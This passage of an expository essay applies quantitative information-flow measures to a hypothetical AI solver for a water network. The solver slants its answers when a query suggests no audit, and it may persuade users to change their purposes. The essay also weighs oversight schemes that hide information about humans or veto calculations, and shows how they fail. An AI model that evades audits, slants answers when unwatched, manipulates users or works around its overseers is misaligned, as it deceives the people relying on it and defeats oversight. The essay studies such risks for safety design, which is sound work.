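| States "sale" or "audit" | 1/8 to 1 | 3 bits |
| States nothing | none | 0 bits |

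A query can leak at most the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest prior probability, which is 3 bits here. Averaging the factors before taking logarithms gives the channel's overall limit of 2 or 1.75.

*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) compares pointwise maximal leakage with *local differential privacy*, a common standard that limits how much more likely an output can be under one secret than under another. Local differential privacy doesn't use the prior, and its measure is infinite whenever one secret rules out an output that another allows. By this standard, the original query form is as bad as one that always states the purpose, because expansion planners never send the long form. The paper gives an example with four secrets and four outputs, in which each secret rules out one output and makes the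 other three equally likely. Local differential privacy rates this channel the same as one that prints the secret. If all four secrets are equally likely, pointwise maximal leakage gives a factor of 4/3 for the first channel and 4 for the second. A channel satisfies local differential privacy exactly when its pointwise maximal leakage is limited under every prior.

A designer who knows something about the prior can therefore avoid hiding more than necessary. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering, 2026) studies databases that add random noise to the statistics they release. If no class of records is very rare, a given amount of noise protects people better than the standard analysis suggests, so the database can add less. A designer who relies on this needs to be right about how rare the rarest classes are. In the water network, audits are among the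 rarest purposes, and they matter most to a solver that slants its answers.

Some designers allow exceptions to a leakage limit. *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (2026) lets a released signal exceed its limit on pointwise maximal leakage with some small probability. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that such guarantees can fail when somebody processes the output further. In its example, two rare outputs, each with probability 1/20, raise the chance of some secret by a factor of 4, and two common outputs raise it by a factor of only 10/9. The system therefore exceeds 10/9 only a tenth of the time. If somebody merges each rare output with a common one, both merged outputs have a factor of 6/5, so the system always exceeds 10/9. Merging reveals nothing new, but it spreads the rare leak over all the outputs,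 and the guarantee fails because it limits only how often leakage exceeds the threshold. The paper proposes guarantees that take the worst case over all such processing.

### Comparing two query forms under several aims

Worst cases protect against unknown aims, but they are a poor way to choose between query forms. The form that states the purpose a quarter of the time is safer than the original by both averaged limits and less safe by the pointwise one. A designer can learn more by listing several aims the solver might plausibly have and calculating the g-vulnerability for each:

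| What the solver does | Without the query | Short or long form | Purpose stated a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the exact purpose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Chooses an appendix | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Slants its answer when this pays | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

For exact guessing, stating the purpose is worse, because the solver is certain to be right in a quarter of cases and is right half the time in the rest, for a success rate of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625. For the slanted answer, which loses 9 under an audit, stating the purpose is better, because the solver slants only when the query names a purpose other than audit. That happens in about 22% of cases (1/4 × 7/8), whereas with the original form the solver can slant after every short query. The two forms are equally useful for choosing an appendix.

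Even scores that reward honest probabilities can rank the two forms differently. The original form leaks more under the logarithmic score (0.5 bits against 0.44) but less under the quadratic score (0.09 against 0.16).

The forms can't be ranked for every aim because neither is a blurred version of the other. Alvim and colleagues describe a theorem that one channel never leaks more than another, under any prior and any gain function, exactly when somebody could produce its outputs by processing the other's outputs without looking at the secret. The statistician David Blackwell proved a similar theorem about experiments in 1951. If a new query form's outputs can be produced this way from an existing form's, the designer can tell that it leaks no more without knowing the solver's aim. But if neither form can be produced from the other, each leaks less for some aim, and the designer has to decide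 which aims matter.

A designer might also be able to infer the aim from the queries a solver prefers. Given a choice between these two forms, a solver trying to name the exact purpose would choose the stated one, and a solver trying to slant its answers would choose the original. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves that finitely many such comparisons are enough to identify which actions an agent would ever take and which beliefs make each one best. A few comparisons of *how much* better one source is than another also reveal the agent's gains, apart from amounts that don't depend on its action. Those amounts don't affect additive leakage, so a designer would need nothing more.

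The theorem assumes that the agent has a consistent aim and that its rankings are genuine. A solver trying to slant its answers undetected would have good reason to hide its preference for the original form, so the method is least reliable for such solvers, which are also the most important cases.

### Weighing help against harm

Hiding the purpose completely would prevent any leak, but the solver sometimes needs to know the purpose to be useful. A designer can measure how much that knowledge helps with another gain function on the same channel. Suppose the solver has to choose between an engineering plan, which suits maintenance and expansion, and a written report, which suits sale and audit. The gain is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

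Without the query, the solver always sends a plan and is right 3/4 of the time. The original form doesn't improve on this, because a plan and a report are equally likely to be right after a long query. If the query states the purpose a quarter of the time, the solver is right in all of those cases and in 3/4 of the others, or 0.81 on average. This form makes the solver more helpful than the original does (0.81 against 0.75) and lets it slant fewer answers (0.22 against 0.5). A designer worried mainly about slanting should prefer it, even though it is worse for exact guessing and some of its queries leak 3 bits.

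The form can be made safer without losing any of this usefulness. The solver doesn't need the exact purpose to choose between a plan and a report, so the query could state only which of the two the user needs, again a quarter of the time. The solver would still be right 81% of the time. But half of the users who need a report are auditors, so a solver told only that the user needs a report can't safely slant it, and the share of slanted answers falls from 22% to 19%. The chance of an exact guess drops from 0.625 to 0.53, and no query leaks more than 2 bits. Since anyone could produce the new queries by deleting detail from the old ones, the change can't help a solver whose aim the designer failed to list.

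Song and Oechtering (2026) study a general version of this problem in *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. They assign a usefulness to every pair of secret and output, set a limit on pointwise maximal leakage, and look for the channel whose least useful result is as useful as possible. Unlike differential privacy, this limit lets them give some outputs zero probability for some secrets, so they can rule out certain bad results entirely.

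A designer still has to decide how much harm to accept for more usefulness. For these payoffs, the average gain from slanting equals the share of answers the solver slants. Stating a quarter of the time, rather than never, whether the user needs a plan or a report adds 1/16 to the share of correct choices and 3/16 to the share of slanted answers. The city gets one more correct choice for every three additional slanted answers, so it might reasonably decide to withhold the purpose.

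## Where does this picture of a solver break down?

Every figure for the water network so far assumes that the solver has correct beliefs about its users, tries to maximize average gain, and learns about its users only from the prior and the query. It also assumes that users write their queries without thinking about the solver, and that the solver's answers don't change what they want. Real solvers and users will violate all of these assumptions to some extent, and some violations are easier to fix than others.

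### Judging one actual query

To judge a single output, Soares and colleagues separate the *belief* that determines the adversary's action from the *baseline*, the probabilities that score the action. The leakage of an output y is then

Σ p(x | y) × g(new action, x) − Σ p(x | y) × g(old action, x)

where the old action is the best one under the prior and the new action is the best one under the posterior. The posterior is the baseline for both. In the program that reveals the first bit of a two-bit secret, where the traditional calculation gave −0.33 bits, the adversary's old report gave each of the two remaining values a probability of 1/16, so it scores −4 under the logarithmic score. The new report gives each of them 1/2 and scores −1. The output has therefore leaked 3 bits.

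For the water network, the traditional calculation under the same score gives 0.75 bits for a short query and 0.25 bits for a long one. The new calculation gives 0.5 bits for each. Both average 0.5 bits, and Soares and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal.

The baseline can also come from somebody who knows more than the adversary. In an example from the same paper, a doctor gives one disease a probability of 9/10 and two others 1/20 each. A test for the first disease, with a 1% error rate, wrongly comes back negative. This lowers that disease's probability to 1/12, so the doctor sensibly drops the diagnosis. By the doctor's updated beliefs, the result was worth 3/8. To an analyst who knows that the first diagnosis was right, the leakage is −1, because the test turned a correct guess into a wrong one.

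The same thing happens when the solver chooses an appendix. Without the query, it attaches the valve list, which is worth 1 to a maintenance crew. After reading the query, it attaches the demand forecast or the cost table, either of which is worth only 1/4 to the crew. Maintenance crews lose 3/4 when the solver reads their query, and everybody else gains 1. The average is 1/2 × (−3/4) + 1/2 × 1 = 1/8, the additive leakage from before. An evaluator who knew each user's true purpose would find negative leakage in half of the conversations, even though the solver was using every query as well as possible. The evaluator should use the solver's posterior as the baseline to find out whether a query gave the solver a reason to change its answer, but needs the user's actual purpose to find out whether the change helped that user.

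A privacy filter that works on average can also backfire in a single run. Soares and colleagues describe a health database that answers a yes-or-no question truthfully two thirds of the time. Its engineers add a second step that changes half of the "yes" outputs to "no". If both answers are equally likely at first, this lowers an adversary's average chance of guessing the truth from 67% to 58%. But if the truth is "no" and the first step outputs "yes", the second step may change that to "no" and so lead the adversary to the right answer. Anybody who inspected only that run would conclude that the filter was harmful.

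All this assumes that one observer is better informed than the other. Soares and colleagues require this because their formula alone doesn't show which observer to trust. Its result is never negative, whichever observer's beliefs are the baseline.

A g-vulnerability limits what a solver can gain, but it doesn't limit the harm that a solver with false beliefs can do. If the auditors toss a coin to choose between the long and short forms, a well-informed solver gains nothing from seeing the query and never slants its answer. A solver that still believes auditors always use the long form slants its answer after every short query, 9/16 of the total, and expects to gain 1 each time. Its real gain averages 1 − 10 × 1/9 = −1/9 per slanted answer, because one short query in nine now comes from an auditor.

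### Solvers that care about risk

An average treats a certain gain of 1/2 the same as an even chance of 1 or nothing. A cautious solver would prefer the certain gain. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* allows for this by replacing the average with a generalised mean, also called a Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean:

V(X) = max f⁻¹( Σ p(x) × f(g(w, x)) )

Here f measures how much the solver values each gain, so the result is the certain gain it would value as much as the gamble it faces.

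Suppose a cautious solver uses the square root for f, so that the step from 0 to 1/4 matters as much as the step from 1/4 to 1. Before the query, each of the three appendices has an average square root of 1/2, and squaring gives 1/4. After either form of the query, the best appendix has an average square root of 3/4, which gives 9/16. The ratio is 2.25, or 1.17 bits, compared with 0.32 bits for a solver that is indifferent to risk. The query is more valuable to the cautious solver because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

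That ratio is above 2, the most that the theorem for non-negative gains allows for this query. The theorem still applies to the average of the square roots, which can rise by a factor of at most 2 and here rises by 1.5, but squaring that average raises the limit to 4. A designer who relies on the original limit is therefore also assuming that the solver is indifferent to risk.

The square root is the case α = 2 on the scale that connects Shannon leakage to min-entropy leakage. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* uses a standard measure from economics to calculate the solver's aversion to risk as 1/(α × r), where the gain r is the probability that the solver gave to the truth. The solver is therefore most cautious when r is close to zero.

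Caution also changes how well audits deter slanting. The square root is undefined for negative gains, but f(t) = −2^(−t) is not, and it gives large losses much more weight than large gains. A risk-neutral solver slants its answer when the chance of an audit is below 1 in 10. A cautious solver with this f slants only when the chance is below 1 in 1,023. Auditing one answer in 500 would deter the cautious solver but have almost no effect on the risk-neutral one. Both slant after a short query, when an audit is impossible.

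The framework handles cautious solvers better than reckless ones. It requires f⁻¹ to be convex, which guarantees that knowing more never lowers the solver's vulnerability on average. This guarantee can fail for a solver that enjoys gambling. Suppose that its only action gains 1 from half of its users and nothing from the rest, and that f(t) = t². The solver values this gamble at √(1/2), or about 0.71. If a query reveals which kind of user it has, the solver values the action at either 1 or 0. The ordinary average of these values is only 0.5, so the information appears to have harmed the solver.

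A solver may also be cautious about getting a bad result with one user, or about neglecting a whole group of users. *Kolmogorov–Nagumo Mean Frameworks for Conditional Entropy* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) studies measures that separate these two kinds of caution. One measure takes a mean over the queries that each kind of user sends, and then a different mean over the kinds of user.

Suppose a solver guesses the exact purpose and must give the same guess to everyone who sends the same form. It calculates its success rate for each purpose, then combines these rates with the square-root mean. If it always guesses maintenance, its success rate is 1 for maintenance and 0 for the rest, which gives (1/2)² = 0.25. If it guesses expansion after a short query and maintenance after a long one, its success rates are 1/2 for maintenance and 1 for expansion, which gives (1/2 × √(1/2) + 1/4)², or about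 0.36. Both rules are right half the time, but the second helps users with two purposes instead of one. The query therefore leaks 0.54 bits to a solver that uses the square-root mean, but nothing to one that counts only correct guesses.

This solver can't choose its best action separately for each query, although the standard theory assumes it can. Guessing expansion after a short query makes sense only because maintenance crews get a correct guess when they use the long form. Kamatsuka and Yoshida prove that at least one measure of this kind has no equivalent in an established framework that works query by query. But they find that, under suitable conditions, merely replacing that framework's average over queries with a generalised mean adds no new measures. They also give conditions under which reading a query never hurts and further processing never helps.

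A designer cannot tell from any of this which f the solver has, and so has to estimate it along with the rest of the solver's aim. The estimate matters most for rare, harmful outcomes, where there is the least behaviour to learn from.

### Users who choose their queries strategically

The channel describes users' habits, which may change if users know that the solver is reading their queries. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a game between an attacker who wants to raise the leakage and a defender who wants to lower it.

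In one example, a secret is 0 or 1, and the defender can run either of two programs. The attacker chooses an input that determines which program prints the secret and which prints its opposite. An attacker who knows which program is running can work out the secret from its output. But if the defender secretly tosses a coin to choose the program, the attacker learns nothing from the output. In an ordinary game, mixing two strategies that each give the defender a loss of 1 would still give an expected loss of 1. Here, mixing the two programs reduces the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 1 to 1/2.

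The auditors of the water network can play the same kind of game. With the usual loss of 9 under an audit, the slanting solver's gain depends on how many auditors use the short form:

| Share of auditors who use the short form | Solver's average gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.375 |

If the auditors all used the long form on some days and the short form on others, and the solver knew which form they were using that day, it would gain 0.44 on average from an even split. If each auditor instead chose by a secret coin toss, the solver would gain nothing, so the auditors' protection depends on hiding the choice as well as varying it.

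Any share between 4/9 and 2/3 brings the solver's gain to zero, but that range depends on the loss of 9, which the auditors may not know. They can avoid this problem by matching the other users, 4/7 of whom send the short form. The choice of form then contains no information about audits, so it can't help the solver detect one, whatever the solver's payoffs.

The attacker may have choices too, as a solver would if it could decide which clarifying question to ask. In another of the paper's examples, the attacker supplies a number and a server compares it with the secret, using one of two programs. Some combinations of number and program reveal the secret, while others reveal nothing. When both sides choose at random with equal probabilities, the attacker guesses correctly 3/4 of the time. Alvim and colleagues prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither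 side gains by changing its own strategy alone, and they give a method for calculating the defender's strategy.

The proof assumes that whatever one side gains, the other loses. That reasonably describes auditors and a slanting solver, but most users want the solver to understand them. A maintenance crew that disguised the purpose of its query might get a worse plan, and it gains nothing from protecting auditors. A more realistic game would give each kind of user a separate payoff that includes the usefulness of the plan, and this proof wouldn't apply to it.

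### Answers that change the user's purpose

Alvim and colleagues mention a different model in which the defender changes the secret from time to time, which makes whatever the attacker has learned useless. Users' purposes also change, but the solver's own answers can cause the change. For example, a maintenance crew that receives a persuasive plan for new pipes may come back next month to ask about an expansion.

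The gain function g(w, x) has no place for this, because x is fixed before the solver acts. The analyst needs another table, T(x′ | x, w), giving the probability that a user with purpose x who receives answer w will have purpose x′ next time. If p(x) is the solver's belief when it answers, its prior for the next request is

p′(x′) = Σ p(x) × T(x′ | x, w)

A solver that optimizes for both requests adds its expected gain from the current answer to the g-vulnerability it can expect on the next request. With more than two requests, the analyst has to repeat this calculation, working backwards from the last request. Decision theorists call this kind of model a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

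Suppose the solver gains 1 for correctly guessing a user's purpose next month and keeps no record of individual users. If it gives everyone a neutral answer now, the purposes keep their original probabilities and it will guess correctly half the time. If it instead promotes expansion and persuades every maintenance crew, 3/4 of next month's users will want an expansion. All of them will send the short form, so the solver will guess correctly for all of them and for half of the remaining quarter, which raises its success rate from 1/2 to 7/8.

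Next month's leakage accounts for very little of this. The prior g-vulnerability is 3/4 and the posterior g-vulnerability is 7/8, so the query appears to add only 1/8. The solver raised the prior g-vulnerability from 1/2 to 3/4 by making its users easier to predict, much as a recommender system can get more clicks by polarising its audience. But because this rise is included in the prior, it looks like something the solver already knew about its users.

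A designer also has to decide which purposes count. Promoting expansion raises the share of correct guesses to 7/8 if they are judged by the users' purposes next month, but lowers it from 1/2 to 3/8 if they are judged by the users' original purposes. Using the original purposes would remove the reward for persuading people, but it would also count honest advice against the solver. If an accurate plan shows that the old pipes are beyond repair, the crew has a good reason to want new ones. No gain function can distinguish such advice from persuasion using the purposes alone, because the difference lies in how the solver changed the user's mind.

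The table T is also hard to estimate. A developer would have to follow users over several requests and compare those who received different answers, and users who changed their minds for other reasons would make the comparison less reliable.

### What the solver already knows about people

A solver that learned a lot about people in training starts with a better prior, so its queries may leak less simply because there is less left to learn. If it always knew the purpose in advance, the leakage would be zero.

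Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a model that measures the knowledge from training itself. A learning algorithm studies one domain, such as planning water networks. An adversary then examines the trained model and tries to make predictions in a second domain, such as what people want. The two domains are correlated, so learning about the first tends to reveal something about the second. The developer chooses the learning algorithm to maximise

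−(expected loss in the first domain) + α × (adversary's expected loss in the second domain)

where α now stands for how much the developer values ignorance of the second domain compared with skill in the first.

If the adversary loses M(w, x) by predicting w when the truth is x, its gain function is g(w, x) = −M(w, x). The secret is the truth about the second domain, and the trained model is the output the adversary observes. The additive g-leakage is the amount by which examining the model lowers the adversary's smallest possible expected loss.

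Kosoy gives a small example. Each technical problem has a random answer, either 0 or 1, and the solver's loss is the squared error. How often each problem comes up reveals something about people, but its answer doesn't. A solver trained only for accuracy would memorise the answers it has seen and output 1/2 for every other problem. An adversary who examined it could then tell which problems had appeared in its training. If the solver instead outputs a random 0 or 1 for unseen problems, the adversary can't distinguish them from seen ones and learns nothing.

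This ignorance raises the expected squared error on unseen problems from 1/4 to 1/2. If one problem in ten is unseen, the average loss rises by 0.025, which is worthwhile if α times the increase in the adversary's loss is greater than that. With a limited number of possible problems and enough training data, unseen problems become rare and the increase in average loss approaches zero.

Kosoy then decided that this version was too paranoid, because it defends against an adversary that knows exactly how the developer trained the model. In a revised version, the adversary knows only the model and the fact that it is accurate in the first domain. The developer also gives the learning algorithm examples from the second domain, to show it what not to learn. The adversary should get some of these examples too, because a model might store its knowledge of people in a form that nobody can read without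 them. An adversary without examples would then wrongly conclude that the model had no such knowledge.

The developer still has to choose a suitable loss M. In the water network, training a model only to be bad at exact guesses could leave it with everything needed for slanting.

Applying this picture to real people is harder still. Mutual information and g-leakage both treat the secret as one of several things that could have been true. A user's purpose varies from one request to the next, but "what humans are like" is a single fact. As a comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* points out, nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. A developer could train an adversary to answer questions about people, but the adversary might learn the answers for itself instead of extracting them from the AI model. Limiting the adversary's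 time or computing power would prevent this, but would also make it easier for the AI model to conceal what it knows.

### Limiting what the solver can work out

In the standard theory, the solver can always calculate the posterior exactly, so it has unlimited computing power. A real solver may have all the data it needs to predict people and still not have done the calculation. Facts that follow from what a system already knows, but take work to derive, are sometimes called *logical information*.

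One idea is to restrict this kind of information as well. The solver would submit each calculation to an overseer with a very good model of people before running it. The overseer would veto any calculation whose result would noticeably improve the overseer's own predictions of how a particular person would respond, such as the person who approves the solver's plans. The solver could still do any amount of unrelated engineering.

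Letting an overseer veto calculations has several problems. The solver can infer from a veto that the forbidden calculation has something to do with people. An overseer that can already predict the person perfectly will approve everything, since no result can improve its predictions. Results that were harmless when approved may become revealing later, when the solver has more time to combine them. An approved calculation could turn out to be a capable AI that looks for gaps in the overseer's judgement.

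The scheme can also fail if the overseer chooses the wrong measure. Suppose the overseer tries to keep the entropy of the person's reply high. The person approves a plan with probability 3/4, and otherwise rejects it with one of eight equally likely explanations, so the entropy is about 1.56 bits. If the solver then calculates that the person will certainly reject the plan, but not why, the entropy rises to 3 bits. The overseer would see more uncertainty even though the solver had learned that the plan would be rejected, which is all it needed to know. A gain function that scored only the prediction of "yes" or "no" would detect the leak.

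The most basic objection is that useful work reveals information about people. Finding a plan that a city will accept, for example, reveals something about what the city accepts. An overseer that blocked all such information would also block the plan. If it allowed the information, it would have to distinguish a plan that people approve because it is good from one designed to win their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid this problem by leaving out human models.

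Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a related use of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. Developers might train an AI to answer questions honestly, but it could learn to predict what a human would say instead. If it knew too little about humans to do that, it might have to answer honestly. Christiano doubts that this would work. It seems inevitable that some information about humans would leak, because anything people have made contains clues about how they think. The training questions and answers may also be enough for the AI to work out how humans see the world.

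Christiano also worries more broadly about "security through obscurity", because a fixed set of hidden facts protects less as a system gets more sophisticated. He would prefer methods that work even if the AI understands people and its own training well, although hiding information might be worth reconsidering if everything else failed.

A well-designed cryptographic system stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Christiano compares this to adding other AI systems to the training process to make it hard to predict, so that predicting it can get harder as the AI being trained improves. Copying everybody else's choice of form also protects auditors, even if the solver knows exactly how they choose.
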